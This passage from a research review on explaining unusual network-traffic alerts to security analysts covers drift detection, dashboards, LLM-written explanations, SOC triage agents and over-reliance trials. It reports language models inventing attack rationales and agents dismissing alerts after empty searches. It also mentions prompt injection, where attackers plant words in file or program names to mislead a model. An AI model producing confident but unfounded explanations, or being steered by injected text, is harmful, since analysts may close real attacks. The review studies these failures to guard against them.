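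Nugraha and Bauschert also compared each list with the features they had altered to create the drift. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Because they had altered five features, a list of one feature could score at most 0.2, and a list of two at most 0.4. The last column shows the score each list would have had if all its features were among the five.

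| Constructed drift | Features listed, on average | Jaccard similarity | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change to infrastructure | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Change in attack behaviour | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Sudden change in user behaviour | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Nugraha and Bauschert attribute the low scores partly to the short lists. This explains the score for the gradual change well, since E2D2 came close to the maximum there. In the other two cases, E2D2 evidently listed many features that nobody had altered. An autoencoder rebuilds each feature using the others, so a change in duration can make it badly rebuild the number of bytes sent. An analyst might then investigate the volume of data sent even though it hadn't changed.

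Even a perfect score would not have shown that the explanations could identify a real cause, because the tests contained no real infrastructure upgrades or new user habits. The researchers simulated an upgrade by gradually doubling five randomly chosen features, and a change in user behaviour by abruptly shifting five features, also chosen at random. The two could therefore be told apart only by the timing and size of the change. A real upgrade would change related features together. If it doubled the number of packets, for example, the byte count would normally rise too.

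The test with real attacks would have been more informative, but the researchers left it out of this comparison because nobody knew which features should appear on the list. They plan to study naturally occurring drift in future work.

The timing of a shift may be more useful than the list of features. E2D2 records its drift score continuously, and different constructed drifts produced different curves. If the score jumps at 14:00 on Tuesday, an analyst can look up what the IT department changed at that time. The analyst would still need to check whether that change caused the shift, because the timing alone doesn't prove it.

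The case for E2D2 is also weaker because methods like PCA can trace drift to particular features too, as Nugraha and Bauschert acknowledge. They argue that PCA may raise alarms about changes that don't affect the intrusion detector. This is a sensible reason to monitor explanations, but it matters more to the detector's maintainer than to an analyst who wants to know what happened on the network.

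### Which period to compare with

Office traffic is very different on a Saturday than on a Friday, but analysts don't need an alert about that. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) found the same problem in data from water distribution networks, where a detector meant to find leaks compared two consecutive windows of time. It detected weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly detected the leak when they were one week long, because each window then contained the same mix of working days and weekends.

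A one-week window would hide the difference between weekdays and weekends, but a monthly payroll run would still stand out. The window would also be slow to reveal a sudden change, and an hour-long theft could easily go unnoticed among a week of other traffic. A SOC could run several window lengths at once, but this would produce more alerts. The explanation should state which periods are being compared, since "more uploads than last Tuesday" and "more uploads than yesterday" may call for different responses.

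The paper's main purpose was to construct data streams in which real drift stays hidden from a detector. An attacker who knew the window length might be able to do something similar, for instance by increasing the volume of stolen data so slowly that consecutive windows always look alike. Comparing current traffic with a fixed reference, as E2D2 does, makes this harder, but the reference gradually goes out of date until every window looks unusual.

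### Whether the change matters to the classifier

Maintainers often respond to drift by retraining the whole classifier without finding out why the traffic changed. That can be wasteful if the classifier barely uses the features that changed, and harmful if a faulty flow meter caused the change, because the new model will learn from incorrect records.

*MFWDD* (Jančička, Soukup and colleagues, 2024) weights the drift in each feature by how heavily the classifier relies on that feature. For example, if the mean packet gap shifts by 2 units and has a weight of 0.05, while the size of the first packet shifts by 0.5 and has a weight of 0.40, the weighted shifts are 0.10 and 0.20. The smaller change is therefore more urgent for the classifier. The paper demonstrates the method on encrypted web traffic that uses the TLS and QUIC protocols.

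Weights like these can mislead an analyst. The classifier that recognises file transfers by packet size alone would give duration no weight, so many ten-hour uploads would not count as drift, even if an attacker were using them to steal everything on a file server.

*Online framework for intrusion detection systems with explainable concept drift detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects drift without labelled data, shows how the model's decisions change over time, and adapts the model while trying to limit the amount of labelling needed. Seeing how the decisions change would help a maintainer distinguish drift that turns hundreds of benign labels into attack labels from drift that changes none. Neither approach shows what happened on the network.

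### From an overall shift to a single packet

In *Model-Aware Visual Analytics for Aligning Data Shift in Network Traffic Classification*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) present a dashboard designed to help people connect the statistics to events on the network. They argue that existing tools give only coarse drift scores and offer little help with locating, interpreting or fixing a shift. Their system combines a neural network classifier with the most effective of several OOD detectors they compared.

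The project overlaps with *Data Drift Detection in Network Data* (Feil, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the dashboard's designers. Feil tested OOD detectors on a neural network with real network data and built an interactive dashboard for experts to detect, analyse and manage drift. Feil treats the experts' decisions as part of improving the model, so the intended users are closer to maintainers than to analysts doing triage.

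The 2026 dashboard lets an expert start with the whole dataset and work down to individual packets. In an invented example, the distribution of OOD scores shows a new bump of high values. A projection, a map that places traffic close together if the classifier represents it similarly, shows that most of the bump is one compact cluster. A summary by class shows that the classifier has labelled nearly all of it as file transfer. The expert then opens a single packet and sees which bytes contributed most to that label.

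Moving between these views makes an expert less likely to miss a rare attack. An expert who sees three points far from the main cluster can open them before accepting that an update explains all the flows. The expert can still miss an attack, because a projection reduces many dimensions to two and may draw different flows on top of each other. The packet view also explains only the label "file transfer", not the OOD score.

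Cherepanov and colleagues found in a qualitative evaluation that the system helped practitioners detect shifts, put them in context using their own knowledge and plan corrective actions. This supports the basic design, since practitioners could get from a score to a possible response. The evaluation didn't measure how often they would identify the right cause or how much time the dashboard saved.

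In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov and colleagues look back on this study and an earlier one with experts, and conclude that explanations serve mainly as an interface between model developers and network analysts. Highlighted bytes or fields meant little on their own, so experts had to relate them to protocols and to what the applications do. For example, one classifier identifies encrypted Spotify traffic by its destination port. Software can establish that the classifier relies on the port, but a network expert has to judge that this is a quirk of the dataset and recommend hiding the port before retraining.

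Combining explanations from many packets showed that only the first bytes of the encrypted payload consistently contributed to the classifier's predictions. This makes sense because properly encrypted data should look random, while the start of a payload often contains readable protocol information. In the dashboard study, restricting the classifier to the informative part of the payload didn't reduce its performance. A single packet's explanation could have suggested this pattern, but it would have been weak grounds for redesigning the input.

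The best way to combine explanations is still an open question. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest comparing averages over a whole application class with averages over only the most similar samples. For flagged traffic, averaging only the most similar samples seems much safer, because a classifier without a suitable class may label a new backup client, a video upload and a data theft all as file transfer. The average of their explanations would not describe any of them.

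Counting packets instead of flows can also change which traffic a summary describes. In the benchmark that Cherepanov and colleagues examined, 93% of Spotify's combinations of ports and protocol occurred with no other application, but those combinations carried only 25% of its packets. A few very large flows carried most of the rest, so a summary based on packets would mainly describe them rather than the many small flows that dominate a count of flows. A short malicious connection could be one flow in 500 but only one packet in a million, so an analyst should know whether a dashboard counts flows or packets.

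## Evidence from outside the flow record, and language models that write explanations

Flow records lack the local knowledge that an expert brings to a dashboard, but sources like process logs and change tickets contain some of the missing evidence. Language models can search for that evidence and explain it in plain English, and the better designs now do this well on benchmarks. But they write just as fluently when the evidence is missing, so an analyst can't judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds.

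### Two causes, one record

Like a detector, a language model that receives only the flow record *x* can't distinguish a backup from a theft that produces the same record. A more powerful model doesn't help, because it still has the same input. Methods that use random samples, such as LIME, may give a different answer each time they run, but they are no more likely to point to theft when the record came from a theft than when it came from a backup.

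The record can still make one cause more likely than another:

P(backup | *x*) / P(theft | *x*) = [P(*x* | backup) / P(*x* | theft)] × [P(backup) / P(theft)]

Here P(*x* | backup) is how often a backup produces this record, and the last ratio compares how common backups and thefts are. If most backups produce this record and few thefts do, the record is evidence for a backup. But a method that relies on the record will label every such flow a backup, including the thefts.

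Suppose that of 1,000 flows with the same record as the office computer's 1.2 GB upload, 900 are backups, 90 are employees' videos, nine are merged sessions and one is a theft. (The figures in this example are invented.) The best answer from the record alone is "backup", which is right 90% of the time but wrong about the theft. Now suppose a log on the computer shows that the connection was opened by a copying tool the computer had never run before. If that is true of one in 1,000 backups or merged sessions, one in 100 video uploads and half of thefts, the probability of theft rises from 0.1% to about 22%. The upload is still probably harmless, but few analysts would close the alert without another check.

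Exact duplicates are rare among flow records because two transfers hardly ever have identical timing, but the argument still holds if the small differences between records are unrelated to the cause. Log entries can be more alike. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) looked for attack alerts whose log lines matched harmless ones in everything except the timestamp and process number, and found three among 225. Their best system missed all three, even though it could also search the surrounding records.

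Adding a single piece of information can help a great deal. A TLS fingerprint is a string computed from the message that opens an encrypted connection, and operators use it to guess which program is connecting. *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020) reports that hundreds of programs can share one fingerprint. Its method looks up both the fingerprint and the destination in a database that links fingerprints, programs and destinations. The database draws on host and network data from over 50 million connections a day. The method identified programs with an F1 above 0.99. A new backup client that contacts a new server would be harder to identify, because the database might contain neither. *Towards Identification of Network Applications in Encrypted Traffic* notes that fingerprinting often works poorly on new or updated applications.

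### Evidence that separates the four causes

The table sets out what an analyst would probably find for each possible cause of the 1.2 GB upload.

| Evidence | Backup client | Employee's video | Data theft | Merged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-meter settings | No change | No change | No change | Longer timeouts |
| History of the computer | Much higher hourly total | Much higher hourly total | Much higher hourly total | Usual hourly total |
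| DNS queries (lookups of server names) | Backup vendor or cloud storage | Video site | Unknown name or cloud storage | Familiar names |
| Software inventory | New client | No change | No change, or an unapproved program | No change |
| Process log | Backup client | Browser | Copying tool, browser or backup client | Usual programs |
| Change tickets | Approved rollout | None | None | Perhaps a change to the meter |

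The flow-meter settings take the least effort to check, because an engineer looks them up once and the answer applies to every flow from that meter. They may be unavailable if an outside provider runs the meter or if nobody records changes to it.

Keeping the computer's history takes little more than storage, since the SOC already collects flow records. Analysts can use it to rule out merged sessions if the hourly total has jumped, but not to separate the other three causes, because a first backup and a first theft would both look new. A new computer has no history, and many networks reassign addresses, so last month's traffic from the same address may have come from another machine.

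A company that runs its own DNS server can log every lookup the server receives. These logs are large, and they reveal which sites employees visit, so privacy rules may limit who can read them. The log will have no lookup for a flow if the computer had cached the answer, connected directly to an IP address, or sent an encrypted query to an outside DNS service. Even when the lookup is logged, it may show only the name of a large cloud provider that both the backup vendor and the thief use.

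A software inventory requires a management program on each computer. If it updates once a day, it can be out of date just after someone installs something new, which is when it matters most. The inventory usually leaves out personal devices and programs that run without installation.

Process logs are the most direct evidence, because they show which program opened the connection. They are also expensive, because the company needs monitoring software on every computer, a lot of storage, and a way to match each log entry to a flow by time, addresses and ports. If the meter sits beyond a router that gives many computers one shared address, matching also requires the router's records. Printers and cameras often can't run the monitoring software, and an intruder with administrator rights may switch it off.

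Change tickets are easy to search but depend on people reporting their changes, which didn't happen with the new security tool in Alahmadi and colleagues' study. A ticket is still worth looking for because it records permission, which none of the technical sources do.

Even together, these sources might not expose a thief who used the approved backup client with a personal account, because the program, cloud provider and ticket would all match a real backup. The analyst would also need the account name.

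It makes sense to automate the quick lookups for every flagged flow and to use process logs for flows that remain unexplained. A failed lookup should appear in the explanation as a failure, since "no ticket found" and "the ticket system did not respond" support different conclusions.

### Choosing what to show an analyst

With this much evidence, an analyst may not know where to look. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which information helps with which kind of alert. The researchers tested it on alerts from two public datasets, with 83 and 47 features. They sorted the features into groups, such as packet counts and payload information, and the assistant suggested which groups to examine. They call this information context, but it all came from the datasets' own features, so the results are evidence about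 selecting information, not about adding process logs or tickets.

Singh and colleagues had no records of real investigations, so they trained software agents to act as analysts. Each agent requested groups of features before classifying an alert. Training rewarded correct, confident answers and slightly penalized each request. The assistant learned to imitate the agents' choices and then advised the same agents on new alerts. The agents' F1 rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. In about 15 cases, an agent abandoned a correct answer after taking the advice.

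The researchers then tested the assistant on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts with all the features visible and four with only the features the assistant had selected. With only the selected features, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

This is a large gain, but it comes from a small number of answers. Participants got 34 of 52 alerts right without the assistant and 45 of 52 with it. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one kind of alert, a harmless flow that the classifier mistook for an attack. Each participant saw one such alert in each condition, so a different choice of alert could have changed the result considerably.

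In a further condition, participants could switch between the selected features and the full set. Accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and the average time rose to 183 seconds. Participants may have been tired, since this condition always came last, or the extra features may have confused them. If the extra features were the cause, a tool that shows every log it can find might leave an inexperienced analyst worse off than one that shows two or three relevant facts.

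A system that learns from past investigations has the least relevant experience to draw on when a flow is unfamiliar. All the attacks in these tests belonged to known classes. For an OOD flow, a fixed list of quick, simple checks may be a better starting point than advice based on how analysts handled other alerts.

### How a language model turns records into an explanation

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To explain an alert, a program assembles a prompt that may include the flow record, the OOD score, the feature attributions, records retrieved from other systems, and instructions about what to write. The model then generates an explanation that fits both the prompt and the patterns it learned in training. This procedure doesn't require every statement to come from the records. If the prompt contains a large upload but no process log, the model may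 still write "data exfiltration" because its training data contains many reports of large uploads that turned out to be thefts.

*Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024) argued that this outside knowledge is an advantage because explanations would no longer be limited to features that look statistically unusual. In a follow-up, *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such explanations are. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to explain flows that a detector had labelled malicious. One version of the prompt contained only the flow record. In the other, a program added definitions of the features, the names of the protocols, the location and reputation of the IP addresses, and earlier connections between them.

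Two experts judged the explanations of 50 malicious flows. They counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was valid.

| Model and prompt | Uses feature values properly | No invented facts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, record only | 84% | 42% | 26% |
| Llama 3, added context | 100% | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-4, record only | 96% | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-4, added context | 100% | 92% | 80% |

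The added context helped both models and doubled GPT-4's share of correct explanations. Llama 3's results are more worrying. With context, nearly two-thirds of its explanations contained a bad argument, even though it used every feature value properly and rarely invented facts. An analyst who checked its numbers against the flow record would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows how a model can mistake a measurement fault for evidence of an attack. The flow was a small exchange with a web server, with 1,247 bytes sent in one direction and 2,406 in the other. Even with the added context, GPT-4 called this volume significant and suggested data exfiltration, although 2,406 bytes is about a page of plain text. It also treated the flow's duration of over 71 minutes as a possible sign that an intruder was keeping a connection open.

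The flow almost certainly lasted 47 milliseconds, although one field records 4,294,920 milliseconds, or about 71 minutes. Two other fields give the shorter duration, and the recorded speed of 200,000 bits per second agrees with it. Sending 1,247 bytes over 71 minutes would give a speed of only about 2 bits per second. The longer duration is 47 milliseconds short of the point at which a 32-bit counter of microseconds returns to zero, so the software probably calculated a duration of −47 milliseconds and stored it as a large positive number. GPT-4 cited both the high speed and the long duration as suspicious, even though they contradict each other.

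Houssel and colleagues present this explanation as an improvement on the version without context. Their grading guide also lists 71 minutes as the correct reading of a nearly identical value, so the 80% for correctness may be too high.

Another problem is that the prompt described the flow as malicious. All 50 flows were, so the test didn't show what the models would write about a false alarm. Flows flagged as OOD are usually harmless, so asking "why is this malicious?" encourages the model to invent a reason. It would be better to ask what is unusual, which causes fit the evidence, and what nobody has checked.

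GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A model that checked the duration against the speed could have detected that they were inconsistent.

### Fluent, faithful or correct

A well-written explanation can still be wrong about why the detector flagged a flow, what caused the flow, or both. Suppose a language model writes of the 1.2 GB upload, "The detector flagged this flow because of its size. The new backup client was making its first full copy." If the detector had actually responded to the flow's duration, the first sentence would be false. An analyst could still safely close the alert if the stated cause was right, but a maintainer would miss the clue that the meter's timeouts had changed. If the detector had responded to size but the upload was really a theft, the explanation would give a maintainer useful information but lead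 the analyst to close the alert on a theft.

Errors about the detector are the easiest to find automatically, provided the prompt contains attributions for the detector's score. The eX-NIDS prompts contained none, so the explanations could match the detector's reasons only by chance. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes an automatic check. One language model writes an explanation from SHAP values, and another extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and reports mismatches, and the first model then revises its text. With the best model, three rounds of revision reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%.

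He and Martens tested this on general tabular data, but the method would work just as well with an OOD score. The check is only valid if the SHAP values are accurate. It also doesn't cover the reason given for a feature's effect, so "Bytes sent raised the score most, because an employee was stealing customer files" would pass if the rank and direction were right.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied the errors that language models make when they explain decisions such as loan refusals. Five models received SHAP values and wrote explanations for the people affected. The weakest model described the direction of a feature's influence correctly 71% of the time, and the best did so 98.6% of the time. In 86% of the errors about direction, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

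In a third of the student cases, the three most important features all pointed towards passing, but the prompt still asked for an explanation of why the student needed remedial classes. Two models then described some of these strengths as weaknesses. For students who had never failed a class, they wrote that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". A model that has to explain an alert about an ordinary-looking flow is in a similar position, because the flow's features may not support the alert.

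The two strongest models made few such errors, so a company that uses a good model and an automatic check can probably get explanations that match the attributions. Checking whether those explanations describe the event correctly is much harder, because someone has to find out what happened.

### Agents that search for evidence

A language model can also act as an agent, deciding what to look up, reading the result and then deciding whether to look further. Tsegai and colleagues built a test of such agents using recorded logs from a four-day attack. Agents received one alert at a time, searched a working SIEM for related records, and then dismissed or escalated the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were related to the attack.

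They first tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1. These ranged from a few quick searches to repeated investigations that ended in a vote. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The cheapest approach had the highest F1 and the most expensive had the lowest.

Agents often took an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. A search can come back empty because the agent chose the wrong time window or searched for the wrong name. This could be a serious weakness for OOD flows in particular, because a server that nobody in the company has contacted before will have no history, and a new malicious server may not yet be on any list of malicious addresses.

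Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions during its review but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may never be checked again.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. The second challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and the third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

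In one case, the agent that gathered evidence classified seven logins in three minutes as an attack with 95% confidence. Its facts were right, but the challenger pointed out that an email program reconnecting from inside the network would look the same. The final decision to dismiss the alert was correct.

AIDA's improvement is impressive, but the separate challenger may have contributed little to it. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone reached an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may have come from better instructions, such as treating an empty search as inconclusive. Tsegai and colleagues had refined these instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recordings, which could have given AIDA an advantage.

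The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise with a good search. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, which leave many similar records close together. A single careful upload would leave far fewer. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second set of recordings with more varied attacks, but that is a small sample.

AIDA also raised false alarms, escalating 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. At that rate, it would escalate nearly 6,000 of the 500,000 mostly harmless flags raised each day on the invented large network. With GPT-4.1, AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, so processing those flags would cost around $55,000 a day, compared with about $2 for a detector that raised 20 flags a day.

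Tsegai and colleagues scored only the decision to dismiss or escalate. An agent that dismissed a harmless alert for the wrong reason, as the human analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often did, would still be scored as correct. The agents had no access to change records or information about what each computer was for. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding both, since some events remain ambiguous without them.

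### Whether a SOC should use them

Much of an analyst's work is gathering and summarising information, which language models do well. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All had used language models. They were most positive about using them to write incident reports and summarise news about threats, and some SOCs already used models for this work. Many also found them useful for understanding unfamiliar systems. One practitioner gave a model the manual for a Cisco wireless controller and then asked it to interpret an otherwise unreadable log.

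Other research supports this use. According to Thurner and colleagues, Singh, Tariq and colleagues analyzed 3,090 queries to language models from 45 analysts at one SOC and found that the analysts mostly asked for help understanding information rather than for important decisions. According to Houssel and colleagues, Ziems and colleagues found that people who read explanations written by a language model scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about an intrusion classifier than people who read rule-based explanations. The quiz measured how well people understood the classifier, so it doesn't show that they would identify the cause of an alert.

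The practitioners were much more doubtful about incident analysis. One SOC manager said that a model kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night "ticked all the boxes for an exfiltration alert". The model had no information about the company's backup schedule. This case closely resembles the 1.2 GB example, and a change ticket or a list of scheduled jobs might have prevented the mistake.

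About half of the practitioners blamed such errors on missing context, and several faulted their own SOCs for not supplying it. They may be partly mistaken, since most were not experts in language models, but the results of eX-NIDS support their explanation. Almost all of them mentioned retrieving relevant records for the model as a remedy, but only one reported doing it, which suggests that connecting a company's systems is harder than choosing a model.

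Almost all the practitioners rated over-reliance as the greatest risk. It was on the interviewers' list of five risks, which may have drawn attention to it, but the practitioners gave specific reasons. The same SOC manager expected people to skip one review because the model had been right so far, and then to keep skipping them. Another practitioner warned that a model's wrong answers can still sound persuasive, so an explanation could increase trust in a bad answer. Some thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although inexperienced analysts have the most to gain from using one.

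Outside evidence also gives attackers a way to influence the explanation. Many practitioners warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to a model in text that it will read. This is hard to do with the numbers in a flow record, but a website name, a file name or a log message can contain words that the attacker chose. A thief might name a program so that the model mistakes it for an approved backup tool.

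These objections rule out letting a model dismiss OOD alerts on its own for now, but they don't rule out using one to write explanations. Ordinary software can fetch the byte counts, the previous maximum, the process name and the ticket, and insert them directly into the explanation, with a clear note wherever a lookup failed. The language model can then connect these facts, suggest causes that fit them and propose the next check. Analysts should be able to click on any claim to see the record behind it, and a suggested cause with no record behind it should be labeled as a guess.

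## How to test whether an explanation helps an analyst

An explanation helps an analyst if it leads to better decisions than the analyst would have made without it. No published trial appears to have tested this with working analysts and unfamiliar flows. The most relevant evidence comes from a trial on phishing emails, in which analysts missed far more attacks when a plausible explanation wrongly reassured them. A similar trial on flows is feasible, but it would need more than a hundred analysts to be convincing.

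### Four levels of success

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the detector, is stable, names the correct cause, and improves analysts' decisions, but passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others.

| Level | How to test it | An explanation that passes but fails at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Change the listed features and check whether the detector's score changes | Two runs on one flow list packet count and byte count, and either list predicts the score well |
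| Stability | Repeat the explanation, or alter the flow slightly, and compare the results | "Bytes sent" always comes first for a 1.2 GB upload, whether it is a backup or a theft |
| Correct cause | Compare the stated cause with a known one | "New backup client" is right, but it appears in a menu that nobody opens |
| Better decisions | Compare analysts who have the explanation with analysts who don't | |

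An explanation can also fail an early test and pass a later one. For example, a language model's explanation may give the right cause but be wrong about why the detector flagged the flow.

Much of the testing on network data covers only fidelity and stability. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), for example, tests how much accuracy a model loses without the features an explanation ranks highest, whether the same record always gets the same explanation, and how long the explanation takes to produce. These tests take little effort and can rule out a faulty tool before anyone spends time using it, but they do not involve analysts.

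A study with human participants doesn't show whether an explanation helps an analyst if its questions are only about the model. In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), for example, Ziems and colleagues had ten people read explanations of a decision tree's outputs and judge whether different inputs would have changed the result.

Analysts can make the right decision without knowing the cause, as Moosmann and colleagues found. For harmless traffic from software developers, 11 of the 12 analysts made the right decision, but only one could say why. The analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the company's list of equipment. An explanation that just gathered those facts might help.

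### Studies that measured people

In *On Explainable and Adaptable Detection of Distributed Denial-of-Service Traffic*, Feng, Li and colleagues built a detector for attacks that flood a network from many computers at once. It compares current traffic with known normal and attack traffic. Its explanations include how far the traffic is from normal, a plot of the comparison, and an estimate of how far the attack has progressed.

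Twenty-three people tried these explanations, 15 of them with expertise in such attacks. After a 15-minute introduction, they answered 25 questions, some about whether the explanations were clear and others that required them to interpret an attack and recommend a response. Most participants agreed that the explanations helped them understand the attack. But there was no comparison group without the explanations, so the test can't show how many people would have chosen the right response from ordinary traffic counts. Floods are also easier to explain than a single odd upload, because the volume of traffic causes the damage.

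Feng and colleagues also ran the detector for three months at a regional internet exchange, where it raised 21 alarms that the operators had not reported. According to the explanations, most of these were at an early or undecided stage, so administrators could choose to ignore them. But nobody established whether the alarms were small attacks or mistakes, so it's unclear whether ignoring them would have been right.

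Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report much larger gains, but they simulated the analysts. They compared a plain label, a raw confidence score, and a corrected score with a recommendation that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is. The simulated analysts escalated alerts scoring above 0.5 with the plain label, 0.7 with the raw score, and 0.09 with the recommendation. With a random forest as the classifier, missed attacks fell from 27,400 with the plain label to 77 with the recommendation, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

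Escalating at a lower score nearly always catches more attacks, so this result mostly reflects the thresholds that Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed. Their extra safety rule, which escalates alerts with probabilities near 0.5, could not have changed any decision because those alerts already exceed the 0.09 threshold. Their planned study with 40 people would be much better evidence, but each person would judge the same alerts under all three displays and might remember some of them.

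*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* measured people's decisions. Its 24 participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, each judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI recommendation.

| Explanation of the recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
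| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

This is encouraging, since a confidence display resembles a bare OOD score and people did better when shown more than that. But people made only 96 decisions with each style, and the paper does not report how often the recommendations were wrong. If the recommendations were nearly always right, people could have improved just by agreeing with them more often.

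Studies of anomaly detectors are more relevant to unfamiliar traffic. *Situ* describes a system that finds the most unusual events on a network and shows context to help operators understand them. A large organisation's SOC used the system, and professionals reviewed it. *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* examined how six US Navy SOC analysts used Situ and another tool on an isolated test network, and found several serious usability problems. Neither study tested whether the explanations improved triage. The evaluation of the 2026 dashboard by Cherepanov and colleagues was qualitative, and nearly all of ContextBuddy's human participants had never used an intrusion detection system.

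Kersten and colleagues tested a tool with working junior analysts. The tool added a list of checks to the SIEM and retrieved some of the information automatically. Analysts with the tool looked at related alerts in every investigation of an attack, compared with half of those investigations without it, and needed fewer steps. The study compared four analysts with the tool to five who had worked without it about a year earlier. It mainly measured how analysts investigated, but it suggests that a tool can get them to check the history they usually skip.

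### When a wrong explanation is convincing

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. A trial that uses only correct explanations can't detect the first kind.

The trial in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) included planted errors. It randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The first group had no help. The second group saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent with brief reasons, and the emails the agent considered malicious came first. The third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

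The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced some by changing its verdicts. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email whose verdict had been changed to harmless. The reason given for that verdict was taken from a harmless email on a similar subject, so it sounded plausible. Of the analysts who saw this verdict and reason, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without help. Wrongly labeling a harmless email malicious had little effect, since 54% of analysts who saw that verdict called the email malicious, compared with 48% of those who didn't see it.

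False reassurance was therefore much more harmful than false alarm. This is a serious problem for OOD explanations because most flagged flows are harmless, so a good tool will usually reassure the analyst. The trial can't separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict because analysts saw both, and the order of the emails may also have affected the results. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent labels harmless, and that the agent should close them itself. This makes sense if the agent's error rate has been measured well, but a SOC is unlikely to have such a measurement for explanations of traffic it has never seen.

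Explanations can also seem to improve people's judgement when they only make people agree with advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If those rates held elsewhere and the advice was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by about 4 percentage points. If the advice was right only 30% of the time, they would lower accuracy slightly. A trial that includes little wrong advice can therefore make explanations look helpful.

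Experts may be less prone to over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. All four gave experts tasks that resembled their real work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answers. But Bono's participants were professionals, and their pay depended partly on accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. Out of 560 judgements, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

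The effort of checking probably matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. According to research that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews, people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. This is another reason to link each claim in an explanation to the record behind it.

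People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these measurements. Security staff in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and supported by evidence. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend and what people did for a living. Participants could change the inputs and see how the prediction changed. They often found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it did not reliably improve their decisions.

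The experiments also included out-of-distribution cases, such as younger defendants when the model was trained only on older ones. In these cases, people agreed with the model less often when predicting reoffending but more often when predicting professions. Analysts therefore may not become more sceptical just because a flow is out-of-distribution.

### A trial on unfamiliar flows

A trial could give each analyst ten flagged flows with known causes:

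| Number | Cause | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
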